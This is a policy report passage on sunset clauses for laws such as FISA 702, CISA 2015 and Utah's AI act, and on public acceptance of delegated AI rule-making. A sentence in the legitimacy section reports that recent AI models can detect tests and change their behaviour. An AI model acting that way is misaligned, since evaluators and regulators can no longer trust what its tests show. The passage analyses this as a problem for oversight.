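The lapse had little immediate effect. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. Companies must still obey those orders, and they remain legally protected. The court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March 2026. During the House debate, according to the Congressional Record (2026), the Republican chair of the intelligence committee accused Democrats of taking the programme "hostage". Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, answered that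 surveillance would continue at least until 17 March 2027.

That clause protects the country from a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also lets both sides hold out for longer. The pressure will grow as March approaches, because after that the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, and it had 349,823 targets in 2025.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the Section 702 surveillance law. The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to do so before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, held out for a warrant requirement and said real reform had never felt so close (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). *Don’t put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* (Starks 2026) reports that advocacy groups urged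 leaders to keep the renewal out of the annual defence bill. On 18 November negotiators had still not decided.

The 2018 and 2024 renewals made Congress re-examine the law, but the 2026 round produced much less scrutiny. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that wants a warrant requirement, blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, complained that the June bill would have been the third temporary extension in a row without changes. He also read out an article in which Jim Jordan, the Republican moving the bill, had called for a warrant requirement a year earlier.

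### The cybersecurity law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share data about cyberattacks with each other and the government. Congress set it to expire after ten years. The White House and industry both wanted it renewed, but it lapsed on 1 October 2025 because its extension depended on a stopgap funding bill that Congress failed to pass.

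The cyber information-sharing law came back into force when the government shutdown ended on 12 November 2025. It lapsed again for a few days during another funding gap at the start of February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Congress then extended it to 30 September. A stopgap funding bill later moved the end date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). After ten stable years, the law had four end dates in under fifteen months.

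The main obstacle to a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. Paul insists that any long-term version include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Tsebelis left committee chairs out of his general comparison, but the law's end date gives Paul a lot of power because he can threaten its existence by blocking renewal. If the law were permanent, he could only block changes to it.

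In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the defence bill (DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). By then the standoff had lasted more than a year (Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Short renewals also cause some of the same harm as a lapse, because a company can share attack data today but its lawyers cannot promise that the protection will exist next quarter. A policy head at the security firm Finite State called short renewals "counterproductive" (The IT Nerd (2026), *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*).

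### The EU's exemption for scanning messages

In December 2020, EU privacy law began to cover online messaging services, which made it unlawful for companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, as several had been doing voluntarily. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU. Over the next few months, reports about EU users to the American clearinghouse for such material fell by more than half. Police lost leads, though the drop doesn't measure how much more abuse went undetected, because many reports concern copies of the same images.

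EU Regulation 2021/1232 created a temporary exemption that let companies scan private messages for child sexual abuse material again until August 2024. The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, but Parliament and the Council could not agree on it, so they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

Parliament then rejected the Council's plan to continue the exemption without court review, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*, and the exemption lapsed. By late June governments were considering how to revive it. Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) warned that this could backfire. On 9 July Parliament backed a narrower exemption (European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026)). It no longer asked for court review but wanted encrypted services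 excluded. The Council agreed on 23 July, 111 days after the lapse, and the exemption now runs until 8 April 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*.

Here the lapse restored a stricter rule, because the ban on scanning applied again as soon as the exemption ended. This put more pressure to compromise on governments that wanted scanning than on the members of Parliament who cared most about privacy. The concession on encryption was small, since companies generally cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages anyway. Both sides made concessions less than four months after the lapse.

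The exemption has been less successful as a bridge to a permanent law. More than four years after the Commission proposed permanent rules, legislators are still working on them, and each extension makes them less urgent.

### Utah's AI law

Utah passed its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in March 2024. The act requires businesses to tell customers, if asked, whether they are dealing with generative AI. It also set up a state office that can relax some rules for companies testing new products. The legislature set the act to expire on 1 May 2025, one year after it took effect.

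In late March 2025, about five weeks before the act would have expired, Governor Spencer Cox signed one bill that moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027 and another that narrowed the disclosure duty. Doctors and other licensed professionals originally had to tell clients whenever they used generative AI to interact with them, but now they must do so only in high-risk interactions, such as those that involve health data and advice on important decisions. In the same session, Utah also passed a law on mental health chatbots, a subject the new office had studied.

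The legislature tried a rule, reviewed it and changed it, which is close to what supporters of sunsets hope for. Republicans controlled the governorship and both chambers, so the players who had to agree held fairly similar positions. But the legislature softened the rule, as happened in New York and Colorado, and after one year it had little evidence of whether the original duty worked.

The new date of 1 July 2027 gives legislators one more regular session before the act expires. That session opens in January 2027 and lasts only 45 days. If legislators don't extend the act then, its disclosure duties will end that summer unless the governor calls a special session and they extend it there.

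### A temporary ban that became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from introducing new taxes on internet access and from taxing online sales more heavily than other sales. Congress limited the ban to three years, to leave time to work out how states should tax the new economy. It created a 19-member commission to study the question, but a formal recommendation needed 13 votes, and the members were too divided to make one.

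Congress extended the ban anyway in 2001. It let the ban lapse in November 2003, restored it 13 months later with retroactive effect, and extended it again in 2007, when the House voted 402 to 0. After several short extensions in 2014 and 2015, a trade law made the ban permanent in February 2016.

Few people gained by opposing the ban. Internet companies and their customers liked it, and the states that lost revenue had no vote in Congress. Congress originally passed a temporary ban to protect a young industry, but by 2016 the industry included some of the largest companies in the world.

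The 1998 act was a temporary limit on what states could do, so its history is relevant to federal preemption of state AI laws. States that accept a three-year ceiling on their AI laws cannot count on it ending after three years.

### What research finds about sunsets

*Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen's well-known case for sunsets, argues that temporary laws let a legislature act at once on a new risk it knows little about, watch what happens and decide again with better information. Gersen also argues that these laws give Congress more control over the agencies that carry them out, because the agencies have to return to Congress for renewal.

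Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), also thinks sunsets can help law keep up with innovation, but finds that legislators often use them to settle a political disagreement and pay little attention to evaluation. An end date leads to a vote, but legislators will have new evidence by then only if the date leaves enough time to collect data and someone has collected it.

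In *After the Sunset* (2013), Frank Fagan points out that a law's effects can outlast it. A company that has built a testing laboratory to comply with a temporary AI rule will probably keep it when the rule ends. In *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015), Fagan and Fırat Bilgel examined bills from the 2007–08 Congress and concluded that a sunset clause makes a bill more likely to pass. On the scale, this is because the player at 2, with no rule in place, accepts nothing permanent above 4 but might accept a rule at 5 for three years.

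The largest body of evidence comes from US states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 other states followed within a few years. These laws set dates on which state agencies and licensing boards would close unless the legislature renewed them after a review. In 1982 Common Cause, the citizens' group that had campaigned for the idea, counted about 1,500 reviews, roughly one in five of which had ended in abolition. Many of the abolished bodies were small or already inactive. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results, about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws, often because the reviews took so much time and money.

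In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, even though licensing was one of the main targets of these reviews. Reviewers sometimes recommended ending licensing, but members of the occupation objected and few customers came to support the reviewers.

Under the system Texas has kept since 1977, a commission with its own staff reviews each agency about every 12 years, holds hearings and drafts a bill. Texas has abolished or merged around 90 agencies, but it more often renews them with changes. Even this system lets politicians use an agency's expiry as leverage for unrelated bills. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, held up a bill to renew five agencies, including the one that licenses doctors. He wanted to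 force a special session on a bill about which toilets transgender people could use. Legislators renewed the agencies in that session, and the toilet bill failed.

The studies suggest that sunset clauses lead to real review when permanent staff carry it out on a published timetable. Otherwise, legislatures often renew laws routinely, and the laws that do expire tend to lack organised defenders.

### Reviews and limits that end something else

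A legislature can set a date without putting the whole rule at risk. The options differ mainly in what happens if nobody agrees.

| What the date applies to | What happens in a deadlock | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A review | The rule stays as it is | Yearly advice on the definitions in California's SB 53 |
| A power to update the rule | The rule stays, but officials can no longer change it | The rule-making power in the draft Great American AI Act |
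| A limit on state laws | States can legislate again | The internet tax ban before 2016 |
| An exemption | The stricter general rule applies again | The EU's message-scanning exemption |
| The rule itself | The protection ends | Utah's AI law |

A review without an expiry date is the safest of these options, but also the easiest to ignore. California's legislature, for example, can take no action on the yearly recommendations it receives. A stronger version would require legislators to vote on the recommendations within a fixed period, though they could still reject them.

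When a power to update a rule expires, the rule stays as it was last written. A compute threshold then gradually becomes outdated as AI technology changes. The EU's five-year delegation avoids this because it renews automatically unless those who want to end it act.

Canada's Bank Act sets a hard deadline but includes ways to soften it. Banks can't do business after a set date unless Parliament extends it, which forces a review of banking law every few years. No party wants the banks to close, so everyone expects an extension. The act also lets the cabinet add up to six months, and it allows banks to keep operating through an election if Parliament dissolves shortly before the date. The federal AI bill died in 2025 because of a similar interruption to Parliament.

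### Which of these suits an AI safety rule

The case for a sunset on an AI rule is that legislators are writing it under great uncertainty. A duty that makes sense for today's models may be pointless in three years, and an end date guarantees that somebody will look at it again. Supporters may also have to accept an end date to get a law passed at all.

The objection to expiration dates is that a law can lapse because of legislative disputes unrelated to AI. The 2015 cybersecurity law lapsed because of a budget dispute, and Section 702 lapsed over an appointment. An AI safety rule could lapse in the same way just when new models had made it more necessary. Developers would know the expiration date in advance and could delay a release or a safety report until after it.

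An AI safety rule would also have weaker defenders than these laws had. Intelligence agencies lobbied for Section 702 and banks for the cybersecurity law, yet both laws lapsed. The benefits of a safety rule are spread across the public, while its costs fall on a few rich companies. In a renewal fight, those companies would be the side that minds a lapse least.

Sunset clauses work better for provisions that restrict the public or relieve companies of obligations. A surveillance power, a limit on state laws or an exemption for developers can expire without removing a protection, and its supporters are usually well organised. For the same reasons, it may be better to put the end date on the compute threshold and make the duties permanent. A statute could set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years, after which it would fall to 10²⁵ unless an agency had reviewed it and confirmed or changed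 it by rule. Developers would then have a strong reason to want the review finished on time.

That design also has a weakness, because legislators may keep postponing a default that hurts powerful groups. From 2003 to 2014 Congress passed 17 short-term laws to stop a formula from cutting Medicare's payments to doctors, and in 2015 it abolished the formula. Congress would probably also postpone the stricter threshold if it would cover dozens of ordinary models. A smaller drop, such as to half the old threshold, would put less pressure on developers but be more likely to take effect.

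## Whether the public accepts rules changed by faster routes

Several of the faster routes let officials change an AI rule before any elected chamber has voted on it. If people think such changes are illegitimate, protests, lawsuits or a new government could undo them, and this could take more time than the route saved. Researchers test how the way a decision is made affects people's views of it with survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different accounts of the process and then judge the decision. In a conjoint experiment, each person chooses between two options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the chance that people choose an option.

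### Elected members, experts and results

*Why it's not just about the outcome* (Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski, 2018) reports a conjoint experiment with 5,000 people in eight city regions of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Respondents chose between imaginary commissions that would plan a new underground line. Budget overruns had the largest effect. People were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that ran up to 10% over budget than one that ran 20 to 30% over. They also preferred directly elected members to independent experts, and full openness to publishing only the final decisions, but these effects were smaller.

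The preference for democratic procedure did not depend on whether the commission kept to its budget. This counts against John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse's "stealth democracy" theory, which holds that people care little about procedure while things go well. Respondents cared more about who sat on the commission when it could act without further approval from local governments. A veto point may therefore make unelected decision-makers easier to accept. *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, the journal article on the experiment, found no such pattern for openness.

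A new AI threshold passes through several stages, from drafting to enforcement, but few experiments cover decisions with more than one stage (Vittori et al., 2024). A 2017 conjoint experiment with 7,357 people in seven European countries did. Respondents were 9 points more likely to choose a process if independent experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. The effect was about the same if experts carried it out. For the final decision, respondents had no preference between experts and a parliamentary vote, but they favored a referendum over a parliamentary vote by about 5 points. On climate change, they preferred experts at every stage, by 7.5 points for the final decision. They showed no such preference about who decides on security, which is also a technical subject, so the climate result may not carry over to AI.

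International bodies are even further from voters. For *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in 2016. Some read one favourable sentence about an organisation before rating their confidence in it from 0 to 10, while a control group only gave a rating. Both speed and openness raised confidence, by 0.46 points when people read that the organisation acted on time and by 0.43 when they read that it met in public. The largest gain, 0.53, came from reading that it strengthened democracy in the countries it dealt with.

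Five of the six sentences raised confidence in the International Monetary Fund, but none clearly raised confidence in the UN's work on climate change. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may hold more powerful bodies to stricter standards. If so, a body that could set binding AI thresholds would face more demands about its procedure than one that only gives advice.

American evidence is more favorable to experts. Feinstein (2024), in *Legitimizing Agencies*, asked 9,078 Americans how legitimate they found a decision by one of three federal agencies. Some read that the staff who wrote the policy were hired for their expertise and could not be punished for disagreeing with political appointees. Reading this raised ratings by about 0.2 on a seven-point scale for all three agencies. Public participation had weaker effects, and presidential involvement had no consistent effect, although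 the Supreme Court treats presidential control as the source of agencies' legitimacy.

The decision itself seems to have mattered much more. People in the control groups rated a ban on most high-interest payday loans about 5.4 and a relaxation of air pollution limits 3.4. The two cases involve different agencies and subjects, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of loosening a rule. But it does suggest that the public would be less likely to accept a threshold change that freed AI models from safety duties than one that covered more models, whoever made the change.

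### How long people will wait

In *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, Feinstein and Walters (2026) tested whether people would give up consultation for speed. Their 5,805 American participants read that the aviation regulator was considering raising airline pilots' retirement age from 65 to 75. In one experiment, 4,050 participants read about a single procedure and rated the agency on eight qualities, including fairness and trustworthiness. The others took part in a conjoint experiment that also varied how many months the procedure would add, from 4 to 102.

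| Procedure | Rise in the agency's average rating (seven-point scale) | Delay people would accept for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public comment | 0.15 | About 51 months |
| Comment with outreach to groups that might not respond | 0.46 | At least 102 months |
| Talks among airlines, unions, safety advocates and passengers | 0.46 | Between 51 and 102 months |
| Panel of ordinary citizens | 0.34 | About 25 months |
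| Official who speaks for the public | 0.34 | Less than 25 months |

The last column compares each procedure with a four-month process that lacked it. Trump and Harris voters gave similar answers. Combining stakeholder talks with public comment raised the rating most, by 0.63, or about half a standard deviation. Ordinary public comment alone raised the rating too little to rule out chance in the first experiment, but people clearly preferred it to no comment in the conjoint experiment.

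Delay alone began to count against a process somewhere between 18 and 25 months. By that standard, Americans would readily accept the seven months or more that an agency needs to change a compute threshold through notice and comment. But AI keeps changing while a regulator deliberates, unlike the rate at which pilots age, so people who knew how fast training runs grow might be less patient.

### Who people want to write AI rules

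There is little evidence on AI itself. The closest study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between two proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed either at "people's safety against AI harms" or at innovation, came from "government authorities" or "technology firms", and applied nationally or internationally.

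People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to companies and international to national rules, each by about 3 points, but preferences differed between countries.

| Country | Who should develop the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
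| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

On a separate question, whether "AI requires regulation", the average answer in every country leaned toward agreement. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government made a difference to that answer.

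The survey gives some reason to doubt that people would welcome rules written by AI companies. But it grouped parliaments, ministries and independent regulators together as "government authorities", so it doesn't show whether people would mind if the European Commission, rather than the European Parliament, changed a threshold. No experiment seems to have tested this yet.

Respondents with high education, high income and professional jobs favoured government authority more strongly than others, but cared less about putting safety before innovation. Officials and technical advisers mostly come from that group. If they share its views, letting them set the threshold could produce a looser rule than most people want.

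### What the answers are worth

People may not act on what they say about a decision. An AI threshold binds a few dozen developers, whose lawyers will consider the fines before public opinion. Feinstein and Walters came a little closer to measuring behaviour by asking how people would regard an airline that defied the new rule. Respondents judged the airline more harshly when the agency had consulted meaningfully. In a field experiment in Vietnam published in 2019, the political scientists Edmund Malesky and Markus Taussig found that firms that had been able to comment on a draft regulation later complied somewhat better. The result may not hold for frontier AI developers, which are far richer and have more lawyers.

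Most people also never hear of a delegated rule. Feinstein and Walters assume that few of their respondents knew how agencies make decisions, so the survey drew their attention to the procedure. They argue that the same thing happens in life when someone hurt by a rule looks for a chance to object. That is plausible for a pilot forced to retire, but less plausible for someone whom a loose AI threshold leaves slightly less safe, because that person may never connect the added risk to the rule.

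Even when people hear that officials skipped a veto point, they may not mind. Three American experiments used real cases in which President Biden filled agency posts with acting officials whom the Senate had not confirmed, and found little evidence that the public reacted badly.

People may also favour whichever procedure gives them the result they want. Beiser-McGrath, Huber and colleagues argue in *Parliament, people or technocrats?* that people want to move a decision from parliament to experts or voters when that group's position is closer to their own. British attitudes after the 2016 EU referendum fit this pattern. In *Parliamentary democracy or referendums?*, the Hansard Society reported that 74% of Leave voters wanted more referendums, against 47% of Remain voters. Similarly, people who say that experts should set the AI threshold may say so because they expect experts to be strict.

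Public opinion can still affect the faster routes, because legislators decide how much power to delegate. Ershova, Yordanova and Khokhlova (2023) argue in *Constraining the European Commission to please the public* that Parliament and the Council leave the Commission less discretion when the public is sceptical and a policy is contested. If so, one unpopular delegated act on AI could lead legislators to limit the Commission's power to adopt the next one.

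### Good results or elected judgment

Theorists disagree over whether good results can justify letting unelected experts decide. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who introduced the distinction between input and output legitimacy, held that either could justify the EU's authority. In the 1990s Giandomenico Majone defended independent European regulators on the basis of results. He argued that experts with a clear mandate will serve the public better than politicians facing election when a policy can leave everyone better off, but that elected bodies should keep control of policies that take from some people and give to others. Andreas Føllesdal and Simon Hix replied in 2006 that few policies fit neatly into either category. Even when everyone can gain, they argued, someone must choose who gains most, and voters need a way to contest that choice.

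Suppose an agency finds that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover nine of the ten most dangerous models and 60 harmless ones, while 10²⁶ would cover six of the ten and 10 harmless ones. Experts can estimate these numbers, but they have no special authority to say whether covering three more dangerous models is worth requiring tests for 50 more harmless ones. Someone who expects to pay for the testing may answer differently from someone who fears an attack.

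If a legislature had already decided that the rule should catch nine in ten, updating the threshold as technology changed would be close to routine maintenance, and Majone's case for experts would be strong. If the law requires only that the threshold reflect "the state of the art", as the EU's does, whoever updates it also decides how much risk is acceptable, so defenders of elected authority have the better argument. But a legislature that leaves the threshold unchanged as technology changes is also making a choice about risk, without anyone having to defend it.

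Results are also harder to see for AI rules than in the underground experiment, where everyone could see the overspend. A year without a catastrophe could mean that the threshold was good, or that it was reckless and the country was lucky. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight only works if the overseers can evaluate what they oversee, and notes that recent models can detect tests and change their behaviour. If the agency cannot be sure what a model can do, it cannot easily prove that its threshold works. This weakens the claim that results justify delegation, but it doesn't much strengthen the case for leaving the decision to parliaments, since their members know less than the agency does.

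Rost also holds that legitimate decisions need reasons that the people bound by them can understand and accept. An agency can meet that test by publishing its estimates and explaining why it chose one trade-off over another. The NSA's threshold cannot meet it because it is classified, even if the judgment behind it is good.

### Safeguards that raise acceptance

The evidence is strongest for consultation. Besides the American results, Jan Beyers and Sarah Arras (2021) found that people in Belgium were more willing to accept both an environmental regulator's procedure and its decision when they had chances to take part. The gap between ordinary comment and comment with outreach shows that who takes part also matters. An AI agency that hears only from developers and their trade associations would probably gain little acceptance. Several European experiments that Feinstein and Walters review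 found that consulting people and then ignoring them can backfire, although an explanation repairs some of the damage.

However, Már and Gastil (2021) found that American voters did not see citizens' panels that review ballot proposals as more legitimate after learning how organisers had designed them. Learning that the panels heard balanced partisan testimony may even have lowered trust. People may value being heard even if descriptions of how a process works do not impress them.

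Alexander Ruder and Neal Woods found that ordinary notice and comment did little to make American food and drug rules seem more legitimate, but that openly skipping it could make them seem less so. An agency that used the "good cause" exception to skip notice and comment for an AI threshold would run that risk.

The main evidence on published reasons comes from Edward Stiglitz's *The Reasoning State* (2022). It found that Americans thought a decision fairer and the official more honest when the official had to give reasons, especially if a court might review them. The European Commission must already explain its delegated acts, so this safeguard would add little to its work.

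The evidence that a legislative veto reassures the public is indirect. It comes from an experiment by Strebel and colleagues, in which people worried less about who sat on a commission when other authorities had to approve its decisions. Britain's affirmative regulations similarly need approval from both Houses, but an EU delegated act can take effect if legislators do not object. The experiment did not test whether people would find that equally reassuring.

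None of these experiments varied review dates. The Americans grew impatient after about two years, so they might welcome a fixed date for finishing an update, but that is a guess. Researchers could test it by adding a review date to the next conjoint study of AI rules, along with a choice between a parliament and an expert agency.
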